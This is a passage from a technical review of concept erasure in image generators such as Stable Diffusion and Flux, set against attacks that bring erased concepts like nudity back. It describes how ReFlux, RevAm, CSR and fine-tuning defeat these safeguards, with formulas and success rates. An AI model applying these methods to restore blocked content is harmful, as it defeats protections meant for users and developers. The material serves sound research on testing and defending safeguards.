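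(Wang and colleagues' summary gives 99.8% for STEREO in the first column, but their five separate results average 98.5%.)

None of the thirteen methods removed the named target more than 90% of the time while keeping more than 80% of the neighbours. TRUST came closest, removing the target 94.2% of the time and keeping 76.4% of the neighbours. STEREO stopped nearly all indirect recovery but kept only 18.0% of the neighbours, while SEOT kept 85.1% but leaked 24.5%.

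The theorem can't explain most of STEREO's losses, though. RECE and Safe Latent Diffusion leaked less on the same prompts and kept about three times as many neighbours. But these prompts are ordinary English, and STEREO was built to withstand optimized inputs, against which RECE does much worse than STEREO. The indirect recovery rate is an average over one or two hundred unoptimized prompts, although Wang and colleagues call it a worst-case proxy for ε.

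The choice of neighbours matters even more. All five neighbours of "dog" are dogs (puppies, labradors, huskies, beagles and retrievers). Only 1.8% of them survived after STEREO erased dogs, which a developer who wanted no dogs would call a success. Amara and colleagues likewise count a surviving kitten as a failure to erase cats. Four of the seven neighbours of "horse" are also horses (ponies, mares, stallions and foals). The κ for "horse" is 0.81; mares alone would give 0.78, and donkeys alone 0.41. If only donkeys, zebras and mules counted, κ would be between 0.41 and 0.81, and the minimum in the worked example would be between 0.37 and 0.73.

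Erasure clearly damages some concepts other than the target. When STEREO erased castles, it kept only 32% of similar buildings, such as fortresses, palaces and cathedrals. When it erased horses, it kept only 27% of unrelated concepts, such as cacti and jellyfish. The other twelve methods kept more than 85% of unrelated concepts on average, so their damage falls mainly on concepts close to the target.

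### Does more overlap mean more damage?

In the main experiment, the share of neighbours STEREO keeps falls as κ rises, from 32% for castles through 28% for cats, 15% for horses and 14% for bears to 2% for dogs. Since four of those five concepts have nearly the same κ, Wang and colleagues added snakes, fish, trees, butterflies and cars, with κ from 0.37 to 0.83. Averaged over four methods, the share of neighbours kept again fell with κ, but only from 65.0% to 58.8%, a far smaller difference than the choice of method makes.

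They also tested the formula in its own units. STEREO moved the neighbours' activations by 76 units for castles and by 233 to 257 for the four animals, almost exactly in proportion to κ. Solving for L gives values between 0.0032 and 0.0035, but they measured the movement in one layer and κ in another. In the layer where they measured movement, κ is 0.39 for castles and 0.36 for cats, and using those values makes L vary more than threefold between concepts. The movement does correlate with κ from the other layer, but L is nearly constant only when the two layers are mixed.

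According to Wang and colleagues, clean erasure is possible when κ is low, so a developer can estimate in advance which concepts can be erased cleanly. In their per-concept results, only castles (with SEOT and AdvUnlearn) and snakes (with ESD) passed both thresholds. AdvUnlearn's result for castles is convincing because the named target never appeared, hints brought it back only 1% of the time, and 83% of the neighbours survived. The snake result is not convincing because the surviving neighbours are cobras, pythons, boas and other snakes, and hints produced a snake in 6.8% of pictures, slightly more than the 6.0% for the unedited model.

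Amara and colleagues tested the trade-off more directly by changing what the edit protects. When they erased cats and added tigers, panthers and other similar animals one by one to the list of concepts to preserve, those animals looked better but cats gradually came back. Protecting unrelated things, such as houses and boats, didn't prevent the damage. Amara and colleagues show this with example pictures and don't report rates. In a separate study, eleven people compared pictures of concepts that the developer had meant to keep and preferred the unedited model's versions to UCE's for quality and freedom from distortion.

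### Text prompts and everything else

The theorem defines robustness over text prompts, with the starting noise drawn at random. At ε = 0.1, a prompt may still produce a horse from one in ten starting noises. The definition does not cover learned words, optimized text embeddings, or a deliberately chosen starting noise. Because the sampling process is nearly invertible, an edited model could reach ε = 0 on every prompt and still reproduce a picture of a horse from the right starting noise.

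A stricter definition that covered those inputs would also include every text prompt, so any minimum damage for prompts would apply to it too. But the theorem doesn't estimate how much more damage meeting the stricter definition would cause, or show whether robustness to a noise search is possible.

Mansi, Marzari and Leofante (2026), in *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, partly achieve this by working with embeddings. They start from the observation that measured leakage depends on how long the attacker searches. On edited versions of SD-Turbo, a fast relative of Stable Diffusion, the attack success rate for nudity was 0% after 100 queries. After 10,000 queries, it was 8% for ESD and 65% for UCE, and still rising.

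Mansi and colleagues estimate an upper bound on the chance that the concept returns when the embedding is drawn from a continuous region around the concept's own embedding. The bound holds with a chosen level of confidence and accounts for classifier errors. On average it exceeds the measured attack success rate by 16.2%, which they interpret as hidden risk. But the bound may be well above the true probability, which could explain some of the gap. It also applies to embeddings drawn from a distribution, so it doesn't limit an attacker who picks the worst one.

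### Guarantees that need stronger assumptions

Some work from 2025 reaches more hopeful conclusions using information theory. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) deals with stored representations, such as word embeddings, and not with image generators. X is the original representation, A the concept to hide and Z the edited version. Erasure is perfect if I(Z; A) = 0, where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The most that Z can then preserve is

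I(Z; X) ≤ H(X|A)

where H(X|A) is the information in X that remains once A is known. Suppose there are four equally likely representations, two for each of two groups. X carries two bits, one of which identifies the group. Mapping one member of each group to the same output, and the other two to a different output, hides the group and keeps the other bit.

In that case, only the concept is lost. But the result requires that no representation belong to two groups, and horses and donkeys in Stable Diffusion don't separate that neatly. Reaching the limit also requires the groups to have matching distributions.

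Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, apply similar ideas to image generators. Their method, SCORE, trains the generator against a second network that predicts from an image whether the prompt contained the concept. If the second network can't beat chance, the mutual information I(C; X) is zero, where C is whether the prompt contained the concept and X is the image. From this they conclude that no adversarial prompt can bring the concept back.

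I(C; X) = 0 doesn't rule out prompts that produce the erased concept, because the condition concerns only averages over two groups of prompts. A model might draw a garbage truck for one odd prompt in every million in both groups. The picture would then reveal nothing about which group its prompt came from, but an attacker would need only one such prompt to get a garbage truck.

An erased concept can return in combination with another even when the two are disentangled, although Fu and colleagues also conclude that it can't. Suppose a model has had both dogs and Van Gogh's style erased, and that half of all prompts mention dogs and, independently, half mention Van Gogh. The model never shows the style, but it draws a dog whenever a prompt mentions both or neither. Half the pictures then contain a dog whether or not the prompt mentions dogs, and the same is true for Van Gogh. The mutual information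 is therefore zero for each concept, yet asking for a dog by Van Gogh always produces a dog.

Their bound on leftover information is also wrong. They give it as log(1/(1 − 2e)), where e is the best guesser's error rate, and write that leakage vanishes as e approaches 0.5, but the expression grows without limit. At e = 0.49 it allows 5.6 bits, although C carries at most one bit. When the two groups are equally common, a standard inequality gives a correct bound of 1 − 2e bits, or 0.02 bits at the same error rate. The corrected bound still applies only to leakage averaged over prompts.

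Elsewhere Fu and colleagues take a view closer to that of Wang and colleagues, arguing that erasure always reduces image quality somewhat and that the loss grows with entanglement, though they only sketch the proofs. They also concede that unusual paraphrases may still recover traces of a concept. In their own test, adversarial rewording succeeded 2.3% of the time against SCORE, compared with 25.7% against MACE.

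In *Semantic Surgery*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove guarantees for a method that subtracts a concept from the text embedding before generation starts. They assume that meanings add and subtract like vectors, and that a similarity score nearly always separates prompts containing the concept from those that don't. An attacker looks for the exceptions, where the score fails to separate the two. Xiong and colleagues note that subtracting "gull" and "sparrow" separately would remove too much of what birds have in common. They also add an optional check on the finished picture, because the image network sometimes restores a concept that the embedding no longer contains.

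Concepts are poorly disentangled in the models that researchers have measured. When Amara and colleagues erased one artist and prompted for similar ones, CLIP recognised the requested artist in 61% of UCE's pictures, 40% of ESD's and 23% of Receler's, compared with 69% for the unedited model. *HOSE* (2026), which presents another erasure method, reports that cassette players were hard to remove because they share features with other electronic devices, and that erasing tench lowered accuracy on unrelated classes. Castles in Stable Diffusion 1.4 are closer to being disentangled, though still not fully, with a κ of 0.27. Wang and colleagues put κ at 0.72 in the larger Stable Diffusion XL.

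## Tests on newer generators

Nearly all the experiments described so far used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a 2022 model. Newer open-weight generators differ from it in ways that affect erasure and attack. Flux.1, which Black Forest Labs released in 2024, has a different kind of network and training target, and a much larger text encoder. Other open models produce video, or generate images piece by piece, as a chatbot generates text.

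### How Flux differs from Stable Diffusion 1.4

The main network of Stable Diffusion 1.4 is a U-Net, which shrinks the noisy grid in stages and then expands it again. Flux.1 [dev], the version that most researchers test, is a transformer with 12 billion parameters. It cuts the grid into patches, puts them in one sequence with the pieces of the prompt, and lets every item attend to every other:

attention weights = softmax(QKᵀ), with Q = [Q_text, Q_image] and K = [K_text, K_image]

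Flux lacks the separate cross-attention layers that UCE and MACE edit. UCE's formula relies on those layers always receiving the text encoder's output. In Flux, only the first block receives that output, and later blocks receive text features already mixed with image features.

The training target is also new. Flux uses rectified flow, which places the noisy grid on a straight line between the picture x_0 and pure noise x_1:

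x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · x_1

The network predicts the direction of that line, v = x_1 − x_0, called the velocity. If one number in the grid has x_0 = 0.2 and x_1 = 1.0, then halfway along the line x_t is 0.6 and v is 0.8, and subtracting 0.5 × 0.8 from x_t gives x_0. Predicting velocity instead of noise matters little for erasure, because the noise equals x_t + (1 − t) · v. A program can therefore convert either prediction into the other, and ESD's target keeps its form with v in place of ε.

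The text encoder matters more. Flux gets most of its information about the prompt from T5, an encoder trained only on text. T5's embedding of a prompt has about a million numbers, nearly 18 times as many as the embedding in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Flux also has a CLIP encoder, but *Erased, But Not Forgotten* reports that optimizing the CLIP embedding hardly changes the picture. T5 also represents single words differently. For a nudity direction calculated as in Ring-A-Bell, the paper reports that the nearest words in CLIP's vocabulary were all related to nudity, while the nearest in T5's were "matter", "taking", "according", "leader" and "discipline".

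### Older erasure methods on Flux

*EraseAnything++* compares older methods with its own on 4,703 test prompts. The table shows how much each method reduced the number of body parts NudeNet flagged. Armpits, bellies and feet account for 62% of the detections on unedited Flux, so the second column leaves them out.

| Method | Reduction, all labels (%) | Reduction, narrower labels (%) | FID (lower is better) |
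| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited Flux | – | – | 21.3 |
| ESD-x | 16 | 13 | 23.1 |
| Ablating Concepts | 43 | 49 | 22.7 |
| ESD-u | 48 | 53 | 22.5 |
| MACE | 58 | 51 | 24.2 |
| SalUn | 66 | 61 | 22.8 |
| AdvUnlearn | 66 | 66 | 22.4 |
| UCE | 71 | 75 | 30.7 |
| EraseAnything | 67 | 67 | 21.8 |
| EraseAnything++ | 70 | 75 | 21.7 |

ESD-u's performance dropped the most from Stable Diffusion 1.4, where it had removed 83% of the images with exposed body parts from the same prompts. UCE still erases well on Flux but now damages other pictures. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, Polowczyk and colleagues measured almost the same FID with UCE's nudity edit (17.05) as without it (17.02), whereas on Flux the edit raises FID by more than nine points. AdvUnlearn and SalUn, however, do nearly as well as the first version of EraseAnything, which was designed for Flux.

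These results depend partly on how researchers adapted each method. For its attack experiments, *Erased, But Not Forgotten* modified ESD and Ablating Concepts to train Flux's query and key layers, because training the value layers was unstable. A better adaptation of ESD might erase more.

### EraseAnything++

EraseAnything++ trains a LoRA on the layers that turn the text into queries and keys. One part of its loss is ESD's target in velocity form, and another penalizes the total attention from the image to the concept's word. Setting that attention to zero also erased the concept, but adding stray letters to the word brought it back. The method therefore trains the model instead, and shuffles the words of each prompt so that the model doesn't learn to suppress one position.

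To protect other concepts, a further loss should make the word's attention pattern resemble those of unrelated words and differ from a synonym's. (As printed, the formula has the opposite sign, and minimizing it would pull the word towards its synonym.)

Erasing and preserving often require opposite changes to the weights. If g_e is the gradient of the erasure loss and g_p that of the preservation loss, EraseAnything++ aims to move the weights against

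d = g_e + λ · g_p, with λ = max(0, (−g_p · g_e − ε) / ‖g_p‖²)

where ε is the harm that the developer will tolerate per step. Suppose g_e = (−0.5, 1), g_p = (1, 0) and ε = 0.1. The first number in g_e would harm other concepts. The formula gives λ = 0.4 and d = (−0.1, 1), which reduces the harmful part to the tolerated level and leaves the rest of the step alone. In practice, the program estimates λ from recent changes in the preservation loss, which saves a second gradient calculation. Raising ε from 0 to 0.2 increased the reduction in flagged body parts from 61% to 74% and worsened FID from 21.4 to 22.8, so the usual trade-off remains.

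### Attacks on erased versions of Flux

ReFlux, from *Erased, But Not Forgotten*, and RevAm, from *Revoking Amnesia* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), are attacks designed for Flux. Both papers also test UnlearnDiffAtk, an older attack that searches over real words. The table gives the percentage of 109 prompts for which NudeNet flagged the resulting image. Its last row comes from *EraseAnything++*. ConceptPrune removes neurons tied to the concept.

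| Erasure method | No attack | UnlearnDiffAtk | ReFlux | RevAm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unedited Flux | 44.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Ablating Concepts | 32.1 | 85.3 | 87.2 | 94.5 |
| ESD, η = 1 | 21.1 | 76.1 | 86.2 | 95.4 |
| ESD, η = 3 | 14.7 | 70.6 | 89.9 | 91.7 |
| EraseAnything | 29.4 | 82.6 | 89.0 | 97.3 |
| MACE | 30.3 | 79.8 | 85.3 | – |
| ConceptPrune | 10.1 | 64.2 | 72.5 | – |
| EraseAnything++ | – | 68.8 | 86.2 | – |

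UnlearnDiffAtk keeps the weights fixed and succeeds at least 64% of the time against every erased model. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* says that older attacks show "little ability to reactivate erased concepts" on Flux, which fits the results for Ring-A-Bell but not those for UnlearnDiffAtk. Ring-A-Bell did worse than no attack on one ESD model (11% against 21%), as one would expect from the test of T5's vocabulary. The figures for UnlearnDiffAtk may be too high, because it often produces distorted pictures on this family of models and NudeNet flags many of them anyway, according to the paper's supplement.

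UnlearnDiffAtk more than doubles the rate even on unedited Flux (first row of the table), which has no erasure to undo. Part of its success on the erased models must therefore come from making the request for nudity stronger than it is in the test prompts.

*EraseAnything++* claims the lowest attack success rates on every benchmark, but its own results contradict this. Ring-A-Bell succeeds 22.9% of the time against EraseAnything++, compared with 11.0% against one version of ESD, and ReFlux succeeds slightly less often against MACE than against EraseAnything++. The paper also reports a 71.6% success rate for UnlearnDiffAtk against the first EraseAnything, while both attack papers report 82.6%. The attack papers give 71.6% for a different attack on the same model, so this may be a copying error.

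### ReFlux changes the weights

*Erased, But Not Forgotten* reports that erased versions of Flux give less attention to the concept's word. Its method, ReFlux, trains the model to raise that attention. Maximizing attention alone fails because a softmax share can approach 1 but never reach it, so the scores behind it grow without limit and the picture breaks down. ReFlux therefore adds penalties that keep attention small and spread out. It also adds a version of ESD's target with the sign reversed, so that the concept's word steers the picture towards the concept again, and a term that protects the rest of the picture.

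ReFlux is a form of fine-tuning because it trains a 3.57-megabyte LoRA, so the generator's weights don't stay fixed. Some of what it restores may come from this new training. After one training run per concept, each picture takes the normal half a minute, whereas UnlearnDiffAtk needs more than 20 minutes per prompt.

### Steering Flux with reinforcement learning

RevAm does leave the generator's weights fixed. It trains a small separate network, the policy, which adjusts the velocity at each denoising step. If v is the edited model's velocity for the prompt, the policy chooses a scale ρ and an angle φ, and the sampler uses

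v′ = ρ · ‖v‖ · (cos φ · u + sin φ · w)

Here u is the direction of the velocity v. To find w, the program takes the difference between the edited model's predictions with and without the prompt and keeps only the part perpendicular to v. With ρ = 1 and φ = 0, the velocity stays the same. If v = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), setting φ to 30 degrees and keeping ρ = 1 changes the velocity to (0.87, 0.5). Gao and colleagues allow only small changes to ρ and φ.

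To train the policy, the program draws a few pictures, scores them with a detector and vision-language models, and makes the choices behind the better-scoring ones more likely. On an A100, this takes 2.4 minutes per prompt, compared with over 30 for UnlearnDiffAtk.

For everyday things such as cars, cats and towers, RevAm raised CLIP's recognition rate on EraseAnything models from 25% to 97%, and UnlearnDiffAtk reached 93%. Styles were harder to recover. Under RevAm, a classifier ranked the erased style first in 14% to 68% of cases for Picasso and 6% to 20% for Van Gogh, depending on the erasure method. UnlearnDiffAtk had recovered Van Gogh's style from ESD in 32% of cases on Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the rate on Flux was 2%. Neither attack paper gives the unedited model's score, so the lower rate may mean that Flux is worse at Van Gogh's style to begin with, rather than that the style is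 better erased.

RevAm gives better evidence than inversion of what the weights contain. Its policy sets only two numbers per denoising step, or 56 over 28 steps, compared with 768 for a learned word in Stable Diffusion. The direction w comes from the edited model itself. Fifty-six numbers are too few to describe a cat, so if a recognisable cat appears, nearly all of its appearance must come from the weights.

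Whether the steering brings the concept back is less clear. The program draws up to 45 pictures per prompt and stops at the first success. If an unsteered model showed the concept in 1% of pictures, 45 independent tries would succeed at least once 36% of the time. Gao and colleagues don't report results for 45 tries without steering. For nudity and style, the detector that judges success also supplies part of the reward, so reward hacking may inflate the success rates.

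They also argue that erasure only diverts the denoising path and leaves the concept intact. They point out that the edited and original models predict velocities in different directions, with a cosine similarity as low as 0.52 for ESD and 0.47 for EraseAnything. But destroying the concept would change the predictions too, so the recovered pictures support their conclusion much better than the velocities do.

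### Video models

A video generator has to suppress the concept in every frame, and an average over frames can hide the few where it fails. In *FADE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) measure the "reactivation gap", the highest score of any frame minus the average over all frames. If a garbage truck appears clearly in 4 of 81 frames and not at all in the rest, the average is about 5% and the gap is about 95 points.

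One study erased 16 concepts at once from Wan2.1, an open-weight video model, and reports that image methods adapted to the model left most of the target content in place. Across nine kinds of object, the average recognition rate was 78% for the unedited model, 66% after T2VUnlearning, 16% after VideoEraser and 5% after FADE. The older video methods were designed to erase one concept or category, so this test puts them at a disadvantage.

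FADE's reliance on adapters is a weakness in open-weight models. It makes a UCE-style edit and then attaches a separate adapter for each concept, which switches on when a word in the prompt resembles the concept's name. Li and colleagues write that the UCE-style edit alone leaves the concepts largely visible. A user who has the files could leave the adapters out, or supply an embedding that doesn't switch them on. FADE reportedly has the lowest attack success rates on four sets of jailbreak prompts, but those tests don't cover either method.

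*EraseAnything++* tests whether an erased concept returns later in a clip. Among clips from the video model Open-Sora whose first tenth was clean, the concept appeared afterwards in 7% of cases for both nudity and objects. The rate was 24% when the concept was erased only from the first frame. In a robustness test with existing Ring-A-Bell prompts, 29% of frames were flagged for the unedited model, compared with 8% for EraseAnything++ and 7% for T2VUnlearning.

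Neither team reports a search over embeddings, starting noise or the denoising path on an erased video model. Many video models also accept a picture as the first frame, which gives an attacker another input to optimize. A user could have the model animate a picture of a garbage truck, but the input would already contain the truck, as with half-made pictures.

### Pictures built token by token

Liquid, Emu3-Gen and Janus-Pro don't start from noise. They represent a picture as a long sequence of visual tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a transformer predicts them one at a time:

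p(x | c) = p(x_1 | c) · p(x_2 | x_1, c) · … · p(x_N | x_1, …, x_{N−1}, c)

Here c is the prompt and x_k is the k-th token. A decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels.

ESD works badly on these models unless it is adapted. It compares predictions with and without the concept's name, but if each prediction continues a different picture, the comparison reflects every difference between the pictures. *Obliviate* (Shakibania, Grebe and colleagues, 2026) found that training on such comparisons ruined Liquid's pictures well before it erased the Coca-Cola brand. Its method makes both predictions from the same partial picture, trains on every token in the sequence, and matches whole probability distributions instead of single tokens. *EAR* (2025) also adapts ESD to an image generator of this kind, Janus-Pro.

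A related family of models predicts a whole picture at low resolution and then at successively higher resolutions. *Closing the Safety Gap* (2025) introduces an erasure method for these models because methods built for diffusion models transfer poorly to them. In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026), plain fine-tuning made errors build up from one resolution to the next until the pictures were mostly noise.

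Obliviate cut Liquid's nudity rate on Ring-A-Bell prompts from 91.6% to 3.2%, but these were existing prompts that nobody had optimized against the edited model. No published attack seems to use the weights of an erased token-by-token model to search for an input that brings back the erased concept.

An inference-time search on a model that generates images token by token would have no starting noise to invert, because randomness enters each time the model samples a token. A user can still optimize the text embedding, raise the probability of chosen tokens, or fix the first rows of the picture and let the model continue. Fixing a few rows may not be enough. Shakibania and colleagues noticed that with an empty prompt, the unedited model tends to drift back to neutral content even when the partial picture already contains something harmful. However, Obliviate trains on partial pictures only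 together with the concept's name, so the same rows with different text fall outside its training.

Fixing every token would reproduce any picture without using the transformer, so it would prove nothing about the transformer. These models allow a more direct audit than diffusion models do. The formula above gives the exact probability of a token sequence, so a researcher could compare the probabilities of garbage truck pictures before and after the edit, under many prompts, without any search.

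### Which findings are likely to carry over

Erased models of any architecture are probably vulnerable to optimized prompts, because erasure training covers only a limited sample of inputs. Searches over words have now succeeded on both a U-Net and a transformer. Noise inversion should also work on Flux, because its standard sampler is deterministic, but the inversion attacks described earlier were all on Stable Diffusion. Polowczyk and colleagues got an erased Flux model to generate parachutes again only by training an adapter.

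Results that depend on CLIP are less likely to transfer to newer generators. Ring-A-Bell is the clearest example, and learned words may be another. A word embedding in T5 has 4,096 numbers instead of 768, which gives a search more freedom to supply the concept itself. Predictions about particular concepts don't transfer well either, since Wang and colleagues found much more overlap for castles in Stable Diffusion XL than in version 1.4.

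The evidence on Flux also comes from very few people. Nanxiang Jiang, Daiheng Gao and Zhaoxin Fan each worked on EraseAnything++, ReFlux and RevAm, and the three papers share many baseline figures. None of the papers reports results on FLUX.2, the successor to Flux.1.

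## Comparison with fine-tuning the weights and filtering the training data

Anyone who can run an inference-time search on an edited model has its weights and can fine-tune them instead. Pham and colleagues excluded fine-tuning from their 2023 tests because they considered it trivial. Later experiments examined how much fine-tuning it takes to restore an erased concept, how well this works and what a developer can do to counter it.

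### Training the concept back in

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, took ESD and UCE models with everyday objects erased and fine-tuned them in two ways. The first was DreamBooth, a popular personalization technique. It trains a model on a handful of pictures labelled with a rare made-up word, so that the word comes to stand for whatever the pictures show. The second runs ESD's training in reverse, with the target

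target = ε(x, c\*) + γ · [ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅)]

Here c is the erased concept, such as "church", c\* is a broader one, such as "building", and γ sets the strength. This target adds what the concept's name contributes, whereas ESD subtracts it. The original model presumably calculates the target, because the formula uses a different symbol for that model than for the edited one. An ESD-edited model would be a poor choice, because its bracketed term points away from churches.

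The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the object, averaged over ten objects. The last column comes from tests by Pham and colleagues, who used the same ten objects but their own edited models, and left the weights fixed.

| Edit | Unedited | Edited | DreamBooth | Reversed ESD | Learned word (Pham and colleagues) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ESD | 74.9 | 0.5 | 47.0 | 76.7 | 60.1 |
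| UCE | 74.9 | 11.2 | 58.3 | 48.8 | 59.4 |

Fine-tuning the weights did not clearly restore erased concepts better than a search that left the weights unchanged. On UCE, the learned word did at least as well as either kind of fine-tuning, and on ESD it did better than DreamBooth. Fine-tuning can even make the results worse. The UCE edit had barely affected golf balls, which the classifier still recognised in 68.5% of pictures, but after DreamBooth it recognised them in only 15%.

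Liu and Zhang also report that fine-tuning restored five painters' styles, but their style measurements are hard to trust. They give CLIP similarities of up to 0.97 between pictures and descriptions, while other studies report about 0.3 for a good match.

Both methods are quick. Liu and Zhang timed them on one RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card, where DreamBooth took about four minutes and reversed ESD took about six. The test concept was cassette players, which even the unedited model rarely draws recognisably.

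They conclude that the edits only suppress concepts, because a small change to the weights brings the concepts back. But DreamBooth is designed to add new subjects to a model, such as one particular dog, so its success with garbage trucks doesn't show that the edited model retained anything about them. The argument needs a control in which a model that never learned the object gets the same few minutes of training. Reversed ESD is even weaker evidence if the original model supplies the target, because the training then copies the concept from that model into the edited one. A search with fixed weights avoids this problem because it doesn't train the model.

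### Copying from the original model

Tae, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Score Relearning*, copy the concept openly. Their method, CSR, has the original model draw pictures of the concept, adds noise to them, and trains the edited model towards

target = f(z, ∅) + η · [f(z, c) − f(z, ∅)]

where f is the original model's prediction, which can be noise in Stable Diffusion or velocity in Flux. In the earlier example for ESD, the original predicted 0.2 without the prompt and 0.8 with it, and ESD's target was −0.4. CSR's target is 0.8 with η = 1, which simply restores the original prediction, and 1.4 with η = 2. Going beyond the original prediction brought concepts back more often than matching it.

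On a version of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with Picasso's style erased by ESD, a classifier placed Picasso among its top three guesses for 6% of pictures before CSR and 84% after. The best prompt search reached 70%. For Van Gogh, CSR reached 36% and the best prompt search 30%, and on Flux one prompt search did slightly better than CSR (14% against 12%). In a blind comparison, twenty people rated CSR's pictures 4.5 out of 5 for quality, compared with 4.0 for those from ReFlux, the earlier fine-tuning attack on Flux.

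CSR's largest advantage is speed. It needs one training run per concept, which took 2.4 minutes on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 5 minutes on Flux, using one A100. Prompt searches took up to 52 minutes per prompt.

The comparison exaggerates how much better CSR is at recovering nudity. Averaged over six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, CSR raised the nudity rate from 9% to 40%. UnlearnDiffAtk reached only 3.5% on the ESD model, although its developers had reported 76% on their own ESD model. Tae and colleagues count only the nudity detector's most explicit labels, which explains some of the difference. But two of the prompt searches scored 0% on a model that produced nudity 10.5% of the time with no attack, which suggests the searches were not working properly.

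CSR also requires the original model, which can already generate the erased concept without an attack, so it has few practical uses. A tester could use it to compare edits, or someone could use it to restore a concept to an edited model that has been improved in other ways.

### Training on something else

Fine-tuning gives better evidence that a concept survived erasure when the new pictures don't contain it. In *Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) started with a version of Stable Diffusion trained to draw twenty kinds of object in fifty styles. They erased Van Gogh's style, then trained the edited model on pictures that the unedited model had drawn in the other styles. A classifier then found Van Gogh's style in every test picture from the models edited with ESD and Ablating Concepts, in 78% with SalUn and in 60% with ScissorHands.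 Since the new training set contained no Van Gogh pictures, most of what returned must have come from the edited weights.

Yuan and colleagues argue that these edits leave the weights in an unstable place. Training brought the original model to a low point, where small changes to the weights would only raise its ordinary training error. Erasure pushes the weights away from that point, while the part of the loss that protects other concepts keeps them nearby. In their account, the erasure losses never settle at a new low point, so the weights move back once ordinary training resumes. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and an ordinary error of (w − 1)², and an edit moves w from 1 to 1.3. Further training returns w to 1, even if the developer has deleted every picture of the concept, as long as the error on the remaining pictures is also lowest at 1.

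Longer erasure training helped some methods much more than others. With five times as much training, the style returned in 9% of pictures for SalUn and 12% for ScissorHands, but still in 91% for ESD.

Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026), in *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, trained edited models on up to 500 pictures, starting with concepts close in meaning to the erased one and moving to more distant ones. On an ESD-u model, golf balls came back after 50 pictures and Van Gogh's style after several times as many. Neither concept returned on Receler models. The golf ball result is weaker evidence that the weights still stored golf balls, because the first pictures showed related things and the model may have relearned golf balls from pictures of other balls.

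### Harmless fine-tuning and SPQR

Users also fine-tune models for ordinary reasons, such as adding a drawing style or another language. *SPQR*, a benchmark by Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025), tests whether this weakens safety by accident. It fine-tunes edited models on harmless captioned pictures and checks how often they produce harmful images before and after. The robustness score is

robustness = 1 / (1 + e^Δ)

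where Δ is the rise in the percentage of harmful images. A score of 0.5 means no change, lower scores mean that the model became less safe, and higher scores mean that it became safer. Solving for Δ gives ln((1 − robustness) / robustness), which the table uses to convert the published scores into percentage points. The Ring-A-Bell columns use prompts from that attack, which nobody optimized against these models.

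| Edit | Robustness, ordinary harmful prompts | Change (points) | Robustness, Ring-A-Bell prompts | Change (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RECE | 0.980 | −3.9 | 0.727 | −1.0 |
| UCE | 0.942 | −2.8 | 0.384 | +0.5 |
| ESD | 0.684 | −0.8 | 0.020 | +3.9 |
| MACE | 0.657 | −0.7 | 0.726 | −1.0 |
| STEREO | 0.383 | +0.5 | 0.527 | −0.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.159 | +1.7 | 0.011 | +4.5 |

The changes that Alam and colleagues call a "safety collapse" are small. AdvUnlearn's score of 0.159 corresponds to a rise from about 10.6% harmful images to only 12.3%. On ordinary prompts, seven of the eleven edits they tested became safer after fine-tuning on everyday photographs. When checked against human labels, their detectors wrongly flagged about 10% of safe images and missed about 11% of unsafe ones, so changes of one or two percentage points mean little. The rises for ESD and AdvUnlearn on Ring-A-Bell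 prompts are more convincing.

The kind of fine-tuning matters too. Training a small adapter instead of all the weights raised STEREO's score on ordinary prompts from 0.383 to 0.923 but lowered AdvUnlearn's to 0.087. Fine-tuning on captions in other languages did more harm on average than on English captions, and lowered ESD's score from 0.684 to 0.291.

*How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that edits generally fade after unrelated fine-tuning, and that UCE edits last better than edits made with another method, ReFACT. One of its tests used UCE to balance the genders in pictures of six professions. The study counts any change as a loss, even an improvement. By its measure, average imbalance fell from 0.55 to 0.49 after one kind of adapter training but rose to 0.61 after retraining all the weights.

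Harmless fine-tuning can undo erasure, as the Van Gogh experiment shows, but these results don't support a general rule that it does. The outcome depends heavily on the edit, the concept and the training data.

### Defences against fine-tuning

Yuan and colleagues propose a defence, DiMUM, that follows from their explanation. It pairs prompts for the erased concept with pictures of other things and trains the model in the ordinary way, so that the weights settle at a new minimum of the training loss. When they repeated the Van Gogh attack, the style returned in 17% of pictures, or 2% after twice as much erasure training. DiMUM is close to the relabelling that Kumari and colleagues tried in 2023 and found worse than their own method. The paper's title includes the word "irreversible", but the attack uses no pictures of the erased concept, and an attacker who has some Van Gogh paintings can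 simply train the model on them.

Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, do prepare for that attacker. While erasing a concept, their program repeatedly simulates fine-tuning on it and adjusts the starting weights so that the simulated attack goes badly. If g_c is the gradient of the error on the concept and g_r the gradient on related things that the model should keep, the program reduces

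‖g_c‖² + ζ · (g_c · g_r)

along with a term that keeps the error on the concept high. A small g_c makes relearning slow at first. A negative product g_c · g_r makes relearning destructive, because each step towards the concept damages the related knowledge. Suppose g_c = (1, 0) and g_r = (−0.5, 1). A fine-tuning step of size 0.1 moves the weights by (−0.1, 0), which lowers the error on the concept by about 0.1 and raises the error on the related things by 0.05.

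The defence slowed relearning but didn't stop it. The longest harmful fine-tuning run raised an ESD-u model's nudity rate from 6% to 54% without the defence and from 0% to 38% with it. For RECE, the final rates were 23% without the defence and 15% with it. The defence did better against harmless fine-tuning, which left the ESD-u model at 15% without it and 4% with it. Gao and colleagues also show example pictures of cartoon characters and painters' styles that return after fine-tuning an ordinary edited model but not a defended one, though they give no rates.

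The defence that made the RECE model resistant to fine-tuning did not protect it from inference-time search. UnlearnDiffAtk recovered nudity in 65% of cases without the defence and 63% with it. A developer worried about both attacks needs two separate defences, or one that addresses what the weights still store.

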